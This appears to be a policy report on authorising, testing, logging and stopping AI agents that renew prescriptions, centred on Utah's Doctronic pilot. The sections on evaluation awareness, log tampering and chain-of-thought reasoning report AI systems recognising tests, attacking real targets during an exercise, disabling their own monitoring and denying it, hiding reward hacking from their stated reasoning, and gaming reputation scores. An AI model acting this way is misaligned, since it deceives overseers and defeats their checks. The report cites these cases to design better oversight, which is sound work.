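Many agents now carry credentials far more powerful than a single renewal requires. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the usual credentials as broad secrets that anyone can copy, protected by "controls that the agent itself can be talked out of". These are *bearer* credentials, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief can copy one and use it elsewhere. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this among the main threats to multi-agent systems. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping keys in hardware, with a separate key for each service.

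Single-use credentials reduce the damage further. Once a renewal passes every check, the checker can obtain a credential that covers one order for one patient, names the drug and quantity, and expires within minutes, so a stolen copy would be of little use. The short expiry also makes it easier for a grantor to withdraw the permission.

Hardy proposed a similar solution to the compiler problem, using *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a resource and give the right to use it. The compiler would have held a capability only for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied one for her debugging file. The user in his story would have had no capability for the billing file, so she could not have supplied one.

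*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes letting agents keep standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, including healthcare, it recommends permission that begins when the agent needs it and ends with the task, with human approval where appropriate.

The checks should run when the agent tries to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) places every authorization decision at that point. A patient might start a conversation in the morning, collect tablets from a pharmacy at noon and finish the conversation in the evening. If the checker looked at her pharmacy record only in the morning, it could approve a second supply.

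A lost connection can cause the same problem. If the link to the pharmacy fails just after the checker sends an order, the checker may not know whether the order arrived. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, counts an approved attempt against the limit even when nobody knows its outcome. This prevents a double supply, but it may leave a patient without her tablets until someone calls the pharmacy.

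### Two sources of authority

*Authenticated delegation* lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents, and what that person has allowed it to do. South and colleagues build it from three digital tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The third, a delegation token that the user signs, refers to the other two and states the scope of the agent's authority and when it expires.

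This scheme works well for ordinary delegation, but a patient's signature cannot authorize a renewal. A renewal agent therefore needs a second credential, issued by the grantor. The patient's token lets the agent read her records and shows that she asked for the renewal, while the grantor's credential authorizes the order. The checker should require both and accept each only for the step it authorizes, to avoid the mix-up that occurred with Hardy's compiler.

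Many recent designs derive all of an agent's authority from its user. Surapani and colleagues want every action to stay within what a human user delegated, which would rule out giving the agent a permission the user lacks. *Delegation Without Trust* requires only that each agent's authority trace back to a human grant, so a renewal agent could qualify if a physician or a state official made the grant.

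### No passing the permission on

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the permissions that the smaller task needs, and suggest separate rules about which permissions it may pass on. An agent should normally not be allowed to pass on an added permission, because the grantor evaluated only that agent. Ibrahim and Li express this kind of restriction as a depth limit, K, on the chain of delegation. When K is 0, the agent cannot delegate further.

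The grantor has to control that limit, because the ban would mean little if a deployer could raise K from 0 to 1 by itself. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) criticizes Ibrahim and Li's scheme because anyone who holds a permission can start a chain and agents can extend it, while the data's owner has no separate say.

A ban also avoids what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls orphaned instances, helper agents that keep running after the agent in charge of them has stopped. But a ban doesn't prevent another agent from asking the renewal agent to act. According to the same framework, language models are especially prone to accept such requests because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

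The checker should therefore apply the same tests to requests from agents as to requests from people, and require a verified patient for each one. A patient might reasonably let her personal assistant start the renewal, but she should answer the health questions herself, because an assistant might guess the answers or take them from old messages.

### What the checks cannot stop

A checker can enforce only the rules it has. If the grantor forgets to require a kidney test for a drug that needs one, the checker will approve renewals without the test. The checker also controls only orders, so the agent can still harm a patient by wrongly telling her to stop her tablets. The deployer has to test and monitor the agent's advice separately.

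A permitted act can also have a bad purpose. A patient with a real prescription might renew it to give the tablets to a relative who has never seen a doctor. Every fact the checker examines would be true. The deployer could have a bad motive too, if it earns a fee for each order and encourages patients to renew medicines they no longer need.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent, and Surapani and colleagues count limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the field's main unsolved problems. Pharmacy records help with renewals because they can show that a patient is collecting the same drug through several services, though not what happens to the tablets afterwards.

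False answers are harder to deal with, because only the patient knows whether she feels dizzy, has swollen ankles or takes her tablets every day. The checker can confirm that she answered every question, but not that her answers were true. Home devices are only a limited help, since a blood-pressure cuff can send its reading directly to the checker but cannot show whose arm was in it.

A grantor can limit the harm by allowing only shorter supplies and requiring regular visits. A drug should stay off the agent's list if one false answer could make it seriously dangerous and only the patient can give the true answer.

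## How much evidence of reliability is enough

Fixed checks can limit the agent to renewals, but the agent still has to judge which patients should get one, and it will sometimes be wrong. The grantor should set an acceptable error rate before any results arrive, because once a company has built a product and a state has announced it, almost any score can look good enough.

### Setting the bar first

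A single accuracy score is a poor standard because it counts a late refill and a fatal bleed as equal errors. The grantor should list the possible harms and set a tolerable rate for each. For example, if an agent renews blood-pressure medicines, the grantor might tolerate it renewing a drug that has become dangerous for the patient once in 10,000 renewals, overlooking a blood test the drug requires once in 200, and wrongly refusing a patient once in 50.

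How reliable the agent must be depends on what the grantor compares it with. A typical clinician is the natural comparison if the agent will replace ordinary care. The best clinicians set a stricter standard, which makes sense if patients would otherwise see one of them. The most lenient comparison is with no treatment, and it is fair only for patients who would otherwise go untreated. A grantor who uses that comparison should limit the agent to those patients, since someone with a good doctor could be worse off with an agent that is only better than no treatment.

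Utah's dispute over Doctronic was partly about this choice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had usual practice in mind, while the medical board had in mind a careful physician.

The grantor should also set in advance the number of test cases and what happens after a failure. If a company can restart the count whenever the agent fails, the agent will eventually pass. An agent that fails in 1% of cases would get through 250 cases without a failure in about one attempt out of 12.

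### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent handles n cases without a failure. Call its true failure rate p, and assume that each case is an independent test. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

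| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per 100,000 renewals at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper limit, or even zero, but the record can't show that. A single failure in 250 cases raises the limit considerably, to about 1.9%.

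To show that the agent meets the illustrative bar above, the grantor would need about 150 cases without a wrong refusal, 600 without an overlooked blood test, and 30,000 without a dangerous renewal. A review period of a few hundred cases is therefore enough to check for wrong refusals, and possibly for overlooked blood tests, but not for dangerous renewals.

Such a period is still worth having because it catches common faults. In 250 cases, reviewers are almost certain to see a fault that occurs once in 20 renewals, and have a 92% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 100. The chance falls to 22% for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 renewals, and to 2.5% for one that occurs once in 10,000. Detecting a fault also depends on the reviewers recognizing it.

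The upper limit can help a grantor decide how large the next stage should be. Under Doctronic's agreement as signed, physicians approve 250 cases in advance, and the software then acts first in the next 1,000. Even if the first 250 were flawless, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.2%, which would mean 12 failures in the next stage. Nolla's acne pilot moves from 100 cases to another 400, and the same calculation also gives about 12 failures. Twelve unsuitable acne creams may be acceptable for the sake of learning how the agent performs, but twelve dangerous renewals of a blood thinner would not be.

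### Testing the dangerous cases directly

Few pilot programs will reach 30,000 fully reviewed cases. A grantor can manage with far fewer by testing the agent on the patients it is most likely to harm.

Suppose one patient in 200 has developed a condition that makes her drug dangerous. A group of 250 ordinary patients would probably include only one or two like her, so a clean record would mostly show that the agent approves renewals for people who should have them. Testers can write cases in which a renewal would be dangerous and submit them alongside the real ones.

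If only these patients are at risk, the agent can miss up to 2% of them and still make no more than one dangerous renewal in 10,000, since 1/200 × 2% = 1/10,000. About 150 planted cases without a miss would support the claim that it misses no more than 2%. But the calculation depends on knowing how common such patients are, and the agent will look safer than it is if the planted cases are easier to spot than real ones.

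### Why agreement with physicians is weak evidence

Most of the evidence from Utah's pilots consists of concordance rates, which measure how often the agent agrees with a physician. An agent can score well on this measure without catching a single dangerous renewal. If 99 of every 100 patients who ask for a renewal should get it, a program that approved everyone would agree with a perfect physician 99% of the time. It would pass the first stage of Legion Health's pilot, where the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement. A grantor should therefore also check how often the agent stops renewals for patients who should not get them.

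Physicians are also an imperfect standard for judging an agent's reliability. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that, on primary care cases, physicians' leading diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis 57% of the time, while an AI system called Doctorina matched it 82% of the time. When human reviewers are often wrong, they can mark an agent down for a correct answer or reward it for repeating a common mistake.

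Utah's reviewers also saw only the information the software had gathered, and another experiment suggests that this matters. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes 120 telehealth consultations, divided equally among four groups and scored on the same criteria. Primary care physicians equaled or beat the AI in every area. They scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, compared with 73% for the main AI system, and 90% for their management plans, compared with 82%.

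Some of the largest gaps were in taking a thorough medical history and asking about other symptoms. With only 30 consultations in each group, the exact scores are uncertain. But a physician reading the AI's notes would have had trouble seeing what was missing.

Reviewers may also defer to the agent, especially when they see its recommendation first. Those who work for the deployer, as Doctronic's did, have a further reason to be generous. Reviewers also disagree among themselves, and according to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other. It is therefore unreasonable to expect 100% agreement, but two clinicians reading the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

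The 97% figure from Utah's first results has a more basic flaw. In the process Fierce Healthcare describes, the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. A fairer process would also send a second reviewer a sample of the renewals the first physician had approved.

### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care cases

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), the study Doctronic used to support its application, shows several of these problems. It examined 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first had a text conversation with the software, which wrote a note listing at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then received the note and saw the patient by video.

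GPT-4, a language model, compared the two sets of notes and found that they matched on the top diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. A physician reviewed 97 cases in which the model had found no match on the top diagnosis, although the published totals imply only 95 such cases. The physician preferred the software's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9. In 36 the diagnoses were actually the same, and in 17 it was impossible to choose. The researchers had hoped to hide which note came from the software, but its style made it recognizable.

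The researchers write in the paper that their results "show agreement, not accuracy", because they did not follow patients to find out what happened to them. Doctronic's website nevertheless presents the 99.2% figure under the heading "Accurate Answers". The researchers also acknowledge that reading the software's note first may have influenced the clinicians. All the researchers own shares in the company.

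The published examples show that the software can match the clinician's diagnosis and treatment but still miss a relevant fact. A 66-year-old woman had thrush, a fungal infection of the mouth. The software's note recorded no recent changes in her medicines, but the clinician learned that she had been taking the antibiotic Flagyl the week before. GPT-4 scored the case as a match on both diagnosis and treatment, which was correct by the study's rules. But for a renewal, a recent medicine missing from the history could be the most important fact.

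In another example, the software put a viral sore throat first and proposed an antibiotic if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and immediately treated the patient for it. GPT-4 counted the treatment plans as matching. The 99.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the software misses such facts, and a few examples aren't enough to estimate it.

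The study is somewhat relevant to renewals because 53% of the patients had at least two chronic conditions, and the software had to take a history from each. But the most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, which are new illnesses that usually pass. According to the ACP, a renewal may require a clinician to check laboratory monitoring, side effects, whether the patient takes the drug as directed, and changes in the patient's condition since the last visit. The study measured none of these separately. It supports letting Doctronic test renewals under full physician review, but it doesn't justify shortening that review.

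### Better kinds of evidence

| Evidence | How it would work for renewals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | A physician reads the agent's file and agrees or disagrees | Anything the agent failed to ask |
| Blinded review | A clinician interviews the patient afresh, without seeing the agent's decision | Facts the patient tells neither of them |
| Planted cases | Testers submit cases with known right answers | Dangers the testers did not think of |
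| Outcome data | The deployer follows patients and records hospital visits, side effects and lapses in treatment | Slow harms, and whether the agent caused the others |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients use the agent and which get ordinary care | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |

Blinded review is the best replacement for concordance early in a pilot. The clinicians in the Cleveland Clinic statin study worked similarly. Blinded review costs more than reading files, but the state could require it for a random sample of patients and choose the clinicians itself.

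Only a trial with a comparison group can show convincingly that an agent keeps more people on their medicine. If 20% of patients normally let a prescription lapse and the agent halves that, a trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise in serious harm from one in 10,000 patients to two in 10,000 would take roughly 235,000 in each group. A trial can therefore establish the benefit fairly quickly, but evidence on rare harms has to come from planted test cases and from following patients over a long period.

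### When earlier results stop applying

The rule of three assumes that each case is an independent test. An agent's cases may not be, because every copy of the agent has the same blind spots, whereas physicians' blind spots vary. If an agent's mistakes depended only on the drug, 1,000 renewals of ten drugs would amount to ten tests. This is a further reason to count each group of medicines separately, as Utah now does.

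A second opinion from a different AI system helps less than one might expect. In the primary care comparison, Doctorina missed the reference diagnosis in 27 of 150 cases, and Kimi, a general-purpose language model, missed it in 32. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would both have missed about 6 of the same cases, but the published figures imply that they both missed 15. Some cases are hard for everyone, but Kimi would still have caught fewer than half of Doctorina's misses.

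Users change too. The first patients in a pilot may be honest people curious about a new service, while later ones may have read online which answers lead to a renewal. A low failure rate in the first group puts no bound on the rate in the second, so the grantor needs separate tests in which people try to deceive the agent. Results may also not carry over to new populations, and Hayat and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to patients who do not speak English.

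Model updates are the hardest change to manage because they can happen often and without any visible sign. If an agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and the deployer replaces its model every month, no version will ever have a better limit than 0.3%. The deployer should therefore use a fixed version of the model and tell the grantor before changing it. A full new test makes sense after any of these changes:

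- a different or retrained language model
- new instructions or settings intended to make the agent approve more requests
- a new group of medicines, or a move from renewals to first prescriptions
- a new group of patients, such as children, or a new language
- a new source of medical facts, or the loss of an old one

Neither a correction to the payment page nor a stricter limit in the checker would need one, though the stricter limit might cause more wrong refusals.

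For small changes to the agent's wording or questions, the deployer can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have a physician examine every case in which their decisions differ. This is quick, but it misses the effect of any new questions the agent might ask a live patient, because stored conversations contain only answers to the old ones. If the physician considers even one newly approved renewal dangerous, the change is not small and the full test should start again.

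### Models that recognize tests

Planted cases work only if the agent treats them like real ones. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

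In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in a Chinese news article about the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic looked for such changes. Using tools that read a model's internal state, the company's investigators connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer than it would be in normal use.

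Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nobody real is involved.

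None of these tests involved prescriptions, and a renewal agent has less obvious reason to behave well only when watched. Still, a grantor can take some inexpensive precautions. Testers should submit planted cases through ordinary accounts, at ordinary times, with histories as untidy as those of real patients. In Utah, the state would have to arrange test identities and matching pharmacy records, because an agent could easily recognize a planted patient who had neither. The grantor can then compare the agent's decisions on planted cases with its decisions on similar real ones. If the agent escalates far more of the planted cases, the test results are weak evidence of how it treats real patients.

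### Evidence from driverless cars

A driverless taxi can carry a passenger who has no license or is too drunk to drive, doing for her what the law forbids her to do herself. Driverless taxis have operated on a scale that no medical agent approaches. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected of human drivers over the same distance. Human drivers in these cities have such a crash roughly once every 4.8 million miles, so by the rule of three, a car would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. Waymo's cars have driven 19 times that distance, so chance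 is a very unlikely explanation for their lower crash rate.

The quality of the comparison matters more than the number of miles. Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal rules require, and human drivers' crashes using police records from the same areas. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

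The human crash rate is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has compared its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The crash data therefore show that the cars are safer than the average driver, but not whether they are safer than a sober, attentive one. The average is too strict a standard for a passenger who would otherwise drive home drunk, and too lenient for one who could ride with a careful friend.

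Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. One of the papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo also lets anyone download the data.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American research group, reached a similar conclusion with a smaller estimate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

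The results varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo's own analysis shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different crashes and different years, but a regulator who saw only one would form a very different impression depending on which it was. This is another reason to choose the measure in advance.

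The institute criticizes the data more than the cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Even the independent study, *Rise of the machines*, had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Its researchers sorted the crash reports by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They also limit their results to the vehicles they studied, so another company could not cite Waymo's record as evidence for its own cars.

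Waymo uses a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by test results, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses crash data only afterward, to check whether the argument was right. A prescribing agent likewise needs a safety case before release and a check against outcomes later, because a pilot cannot supply experience comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles.

Judging an agent's reliability also requires a human error rate for comparison. Police records show how often drivers crash, but no equivalent record shows how often physicians' prescription renewals harm patients. Crashes are also immediate, while the harm the Utah Medical Licensing Board fears from outdated treatment is slow. Before reducing physician review, a state could follow two similar groups of patients for at least a year, one renewing through the agent and the other through physicians. It could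 then compare hospital visits, missed tests and lapses in treatment between the groups.

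## Recording what the agent does and withdrawing its permission

Tests before launch can't show how an agent will behave after its model, its users or the drugs it handles change. The grantor then has to rely on records to find out what the agent is doing, and must be able to withdraw the permission quickly if something is wrong.

### What each record must hold

A good record lets an investigator reconstruct a renewal months later without relying on anyone's memory of it. For the patient who takes amlodipine, it might look like this:

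| Part of the record | Entry for one renewal |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The patient, with the reference number of her identity check, and the name of any assistant that started the request for her |
| Authority relied on | The state's agreement, the formulary entry for amlodipine, and the *prescriber of record*, the licensed clinician whose name and number appear on the prescription |
| Facts checked, and their source | Last supply of 90 tablets of 5 mg, from pharmacy records; blood-pressure reading four months old, from her clinic; no new symptoms, from the patient |
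| Versions in use | The language model, its instructions and the checker's rules |
| Decision | Renew 90 tablets of 5 mg; the pharmacy accepted the order at 10:04 |
| Human review | The physician's name, the date, what she saw and what she concluded |

Ordinary software logs often record which account took an action but not the rule that allowed it. When an agent holds a permission its principal lacks, an investigator needs to know that rule. If the state removes a drug from the formulary on Tuesday, the log entry for an order placed on Monday night should show whether the order was lawful.

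The entry for human review should also record how long the physician had the file open, because someone who approves it after eight seconds has barely reviewed it.

Refusals and escalations need the same records as orders. Otherwise nobody can count the patients whom the agent wrongly turned away.

The Cicero Institute's model bill would require companies to keep an unalterable snapshot of every version of their software for two years, so that an auditor could replay a particular decision. The requirement does not cover components the company cannot access, and the bill gives general-purpose language models as an example. In many agents, the language model is the component that makes the judgment. A grantor could instead insist on a model whose supplier promises to keep the same version available, and require the deployer to store all the model's inputs and outputs.

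Keeping records for two years may also be too short. Under Utah's malpractice law, a patient generally has two years to sue after she discovers an injury, but no more than four years after the treatment. The deployer should therefore keep its records for at least four years after the treatment.

In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review. Its agreement does not specify what each entry must contain or how long the company must keep it.

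### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of a mistake, even without a motive to do so. The patching agent described earlier deleted firewall logs simply because someone asked it to clean them up. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

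The checker, the separate program that holds the pharmacy key, should log each order before sending it and add the pharmacy's reply afterward. If it can't write the log entry, it shouldn't send the order. The server that carries the conversation should save the patient's own messages word for word, not the model's summary of them.

The deployer may also want to alter an unfavorable record, particularly after an injury. Engineers can make tampering visible by giving each entry a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing or deleting an old entry then changes every hash after it. If the deployer sends the latest hash to the state each evening, an auditor can tell whether anyone has since rewritten that day's log. The method can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded.

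The patient should be able to read the log entries about her, and her doctor and pharmacist should be able to see what the agent renewed and which facts it relied on. Utah exempted Doctronic's software from the telehealth rule on medical records, so a patient cannot use that rule to demand her records.

A few outside auditors should have legal authority to identify the patients in a small sample of decision logs. In Utah's pilots for first-time treatment, auditing firms and academic health organizations review the logs with patients' identities removed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This protects privacy, but an auditor who can't identify a patient can't compare the log with that patient's pharmacy record.

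The state should also choose which cases it sees. Doctronic's monthly report must include excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, but the agreement lets the company draw the sample. It would be safer for the state to pick the entry numbers after the company has submitted that month's hashes.

### Why the agent's stated reasons are not proof

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is worth keeping in the log because a reviewer may find an obvious mistake in it, such as a misread drug name. But it is not proof of why the model made its decision.

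*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training error at Google that made a model's written reasoning less informative. In one training run, a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The model learned to write less about shortcuts, but not to take fewer of them.

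According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

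If the signs of shortcuts accurately track their number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would have been 126 at the end. Someone reading the model's reasoning would have found about 89 at the start and about 80 at the end, and would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

This was a small run, and Google did not use the resulting model in any product, so the figures may not apply to a medical agent. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It warns that reviewers could see bad behavior and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional, and that later models might partly inherit the misleading style of reasoning.

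Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was especially good at this. Nobody knew it when the model came out, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

A deployer could repeat Google's mistake. Doctronic's proposal describes using a language model to review every patient conversation and feeding clinical outcomes back into training. Neither is a problem in itself, but if a company trained its agent to satisfy an automatic reviewer that read the agent's reasoning, the agent might learn to write whatever the reviewer approved of.

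Auditors can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the model wrote that it approved a renewal because a kidney test was normal, auditors can rerun the stored case several times with an abnormal result. If the model still approves, the normal result can't have been what decided the case. This test requires the same version of the model, which is another reason to keep old versions available.

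### What a random sample catches

Reading every record becomes impractical once an agent is busy, so reviewers usually check a sample, as in the last phase of Doctronic's agreement.

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000, or about two a month. Physicians review a random 10%, which is 200 cases. The chance that they see at least one of the mistakes in a given month is:

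1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

This assumes that the physicians recognize every mistake they see. If they recognize only half, the chance falls to about 10%. The table shows how the result depends on the fault rate and the size of the sample, again assuming perfect reviewers:

| Fault rate | 5% reviewed | 10% reviewed | All reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 18% | 86% |
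| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 18% |

Even a full review finds nothing in some months, because with a rare fault there may be no mistake to find.

With a monthly chance of 18%, it takes 15 months to reach a 95% chance of having seen at least one mistake, and by then the agent will have made about 30. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect common faults, but it offers little protection against rare, serious ones.

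### Other ways to find faults

Reviewers find more mistakes when they look where mistakes are likely. Suppose half of the dangerous renewals involve patients with poor kidney function, who account for 5% of all renewals. Physicians could use 100 of their 200 reviews for those patients and choose the other 100 at random from everyone else. The chance of seeing a mistake in a given month would rise from 18% to about 65%. They would still need the random reviews, because a fault that nobody predicted may well lie outside the group they chose.

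Reviewers might use the log to find other cases to target, such as patients who changed an answer after a refusal and renewals just after a software update.

Pharmacists see every order, not just a sample. They may notice a duplicate supply or a dangerous combination with another doctor's prescription, but they often can't see laboratory results. Every company in Utah's prescribing pilots must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional it employs. However, pharmacists' concerns go to the company first, and the state relies on the company to report them. Automatically sending the state a copy of each concern would fix this at little cost.

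Complaints reveal problems that patients can recognize, such as a wrong refusal or the wrong tablets, but not slow damage to an organ. Utah also has three places to complain. The AI office takes general concerns, the licensing division handles practitioners' conduct, and the consumer protection division handles deceptive business practices. A patient could reasonably send the same complaint to any of them, so the three need to compare what they receive.

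Outcome tracking can reveal harm that no reviewer, pharmacist or patient recognized. Doctronic must tell the state about any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but the agreement does not require it to look for such outcomes. If a patient ends up in the hospital with a bleeding ulcer, her doctors may not know that software renewed the drug that caused it. The state would learn more by matching the log with hospital records, but that takes months and needs a comparison group.

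A grantor with a small budget should probably start with targeted review. It costs no more than a random sample of the same size, and it can catch a mistake before anyone is hurt. Pharmacist reports cost little to add. Outcome tracking is worth the expense once an agent has enough users for the results to be informative.

### Deciding in advance what will stop the agent

Like the acceptable error rate, the triggers for stopping the agent should be in place before launch. For a renewal agent, they might be:

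| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An order for a drug outside the formulary, or a gap in the log | All orders stop |
| A death or hospital admission that a renewal may have caused | Physicians approve every renewal until an investigation ends |
| One dangerous renewal in the monthly sample | Physicians check all similar renewals from the past 90 days |
| Loss of access to pharmacy records | The agent escalates every case |

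The first trigger is strict because neither event should be possible if the checker works. A single occurrence means that it is broken.

Numeric triggers can be much weaker than they look. Suppose the trigger is two dangerous renewals in the same monthly sample. The agent above makes such a mistake once in 1,000 renewals, so it would set off the trigger only about once in five years. Acting on one mistake would cause few false alarms, because an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a mistake in its sample only about once in four years.

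Utah has moved toward fixed triggers for suspending an agent's autonomy. In its pilots for first-time treatment, companies must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. According to the Utah office's FAQ, any of these events immediately pauses autonomous operation, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

Doctronic's older agreement has no automatic pause and sets no deadline for reporting an adverse outcome. If the company fails to meet an obligation, the state may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement ends if the company cannot produce an adequate plan, but it sets no deadline for the plan.

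### Who may stop it

More people should be able to stop the agent than to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually delays patients' care, while restarting too early may injure them. A pharmacist can hold one order. The prescriber of record should be able to stop every order that carries her name, and both the company and the state should be able to stop the whole service. After a serious incident, only the grantor should be able to restart the service, because the deployer may be losing money every day it stays closed.

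Under the Doctronic agreement, either the AI office or the company can end the pilot. The Division of Professional Licensing also signed the agreement but has no right under the termination clause to end the pilot alone, and the medical board can only advise.

Software can react faster than any official. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's active credentials when its reputation score drops suddenly or a monitoring system detects suspicious behavior. The cancellation would extend to any agents working under the first.

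These breakers are better suited to a temporary pause than to a final decision. An attacker might trip one deliberately to shut down a service. A breaker might also fail to trip for a bad agent because, according to the same paper, an agent can inflate its score by accepting only easy tasks. A person should decide within hours whether to lift the pause.

### How fast a stop takes effect

The number of decisions that an agent can still make before a stop takes effect is:

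exposure = decisions per hour × delay in hours

If an agent makes 120 decisions an hour and its credential remains valid for an hour after someone orders a stop, it can make up to 120 more decisions. With a credential that lasts five minutes, it can make up to 10.

The delay also includes the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do, which is usually much longer than the wait for a credential to expire. An agent that issues 2,000 renewals a month averages fewer than three an hour, so a credential that lasts an hour allows few additional bad renewals. But if the state learns of a fault from a monthly report, the agent may issue 2,000 renewals before anyone notices. Credentials that expire quickly matter most when every order is bad, for example because a thief has the key. When mistakes are rare, money is better spent on noticing them sooner.

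Short-lived credentials also make the service more fragile. If the checker needs a new one from the state's server every five minutes, a ten-minute outage there will stop everyone's renewals. With an hour-long credential, most patients would not notice the outage.

Utah can end Doctronic's legal permission almost instantly, because the company's protection stops when it receives notice and the agreement allows notice by email. But an email does not disable the company's pharmacy key, so unlawful orders could still go through. The state needs either control of the key or an arrangement with whoever runs the prescription network to block it on request.

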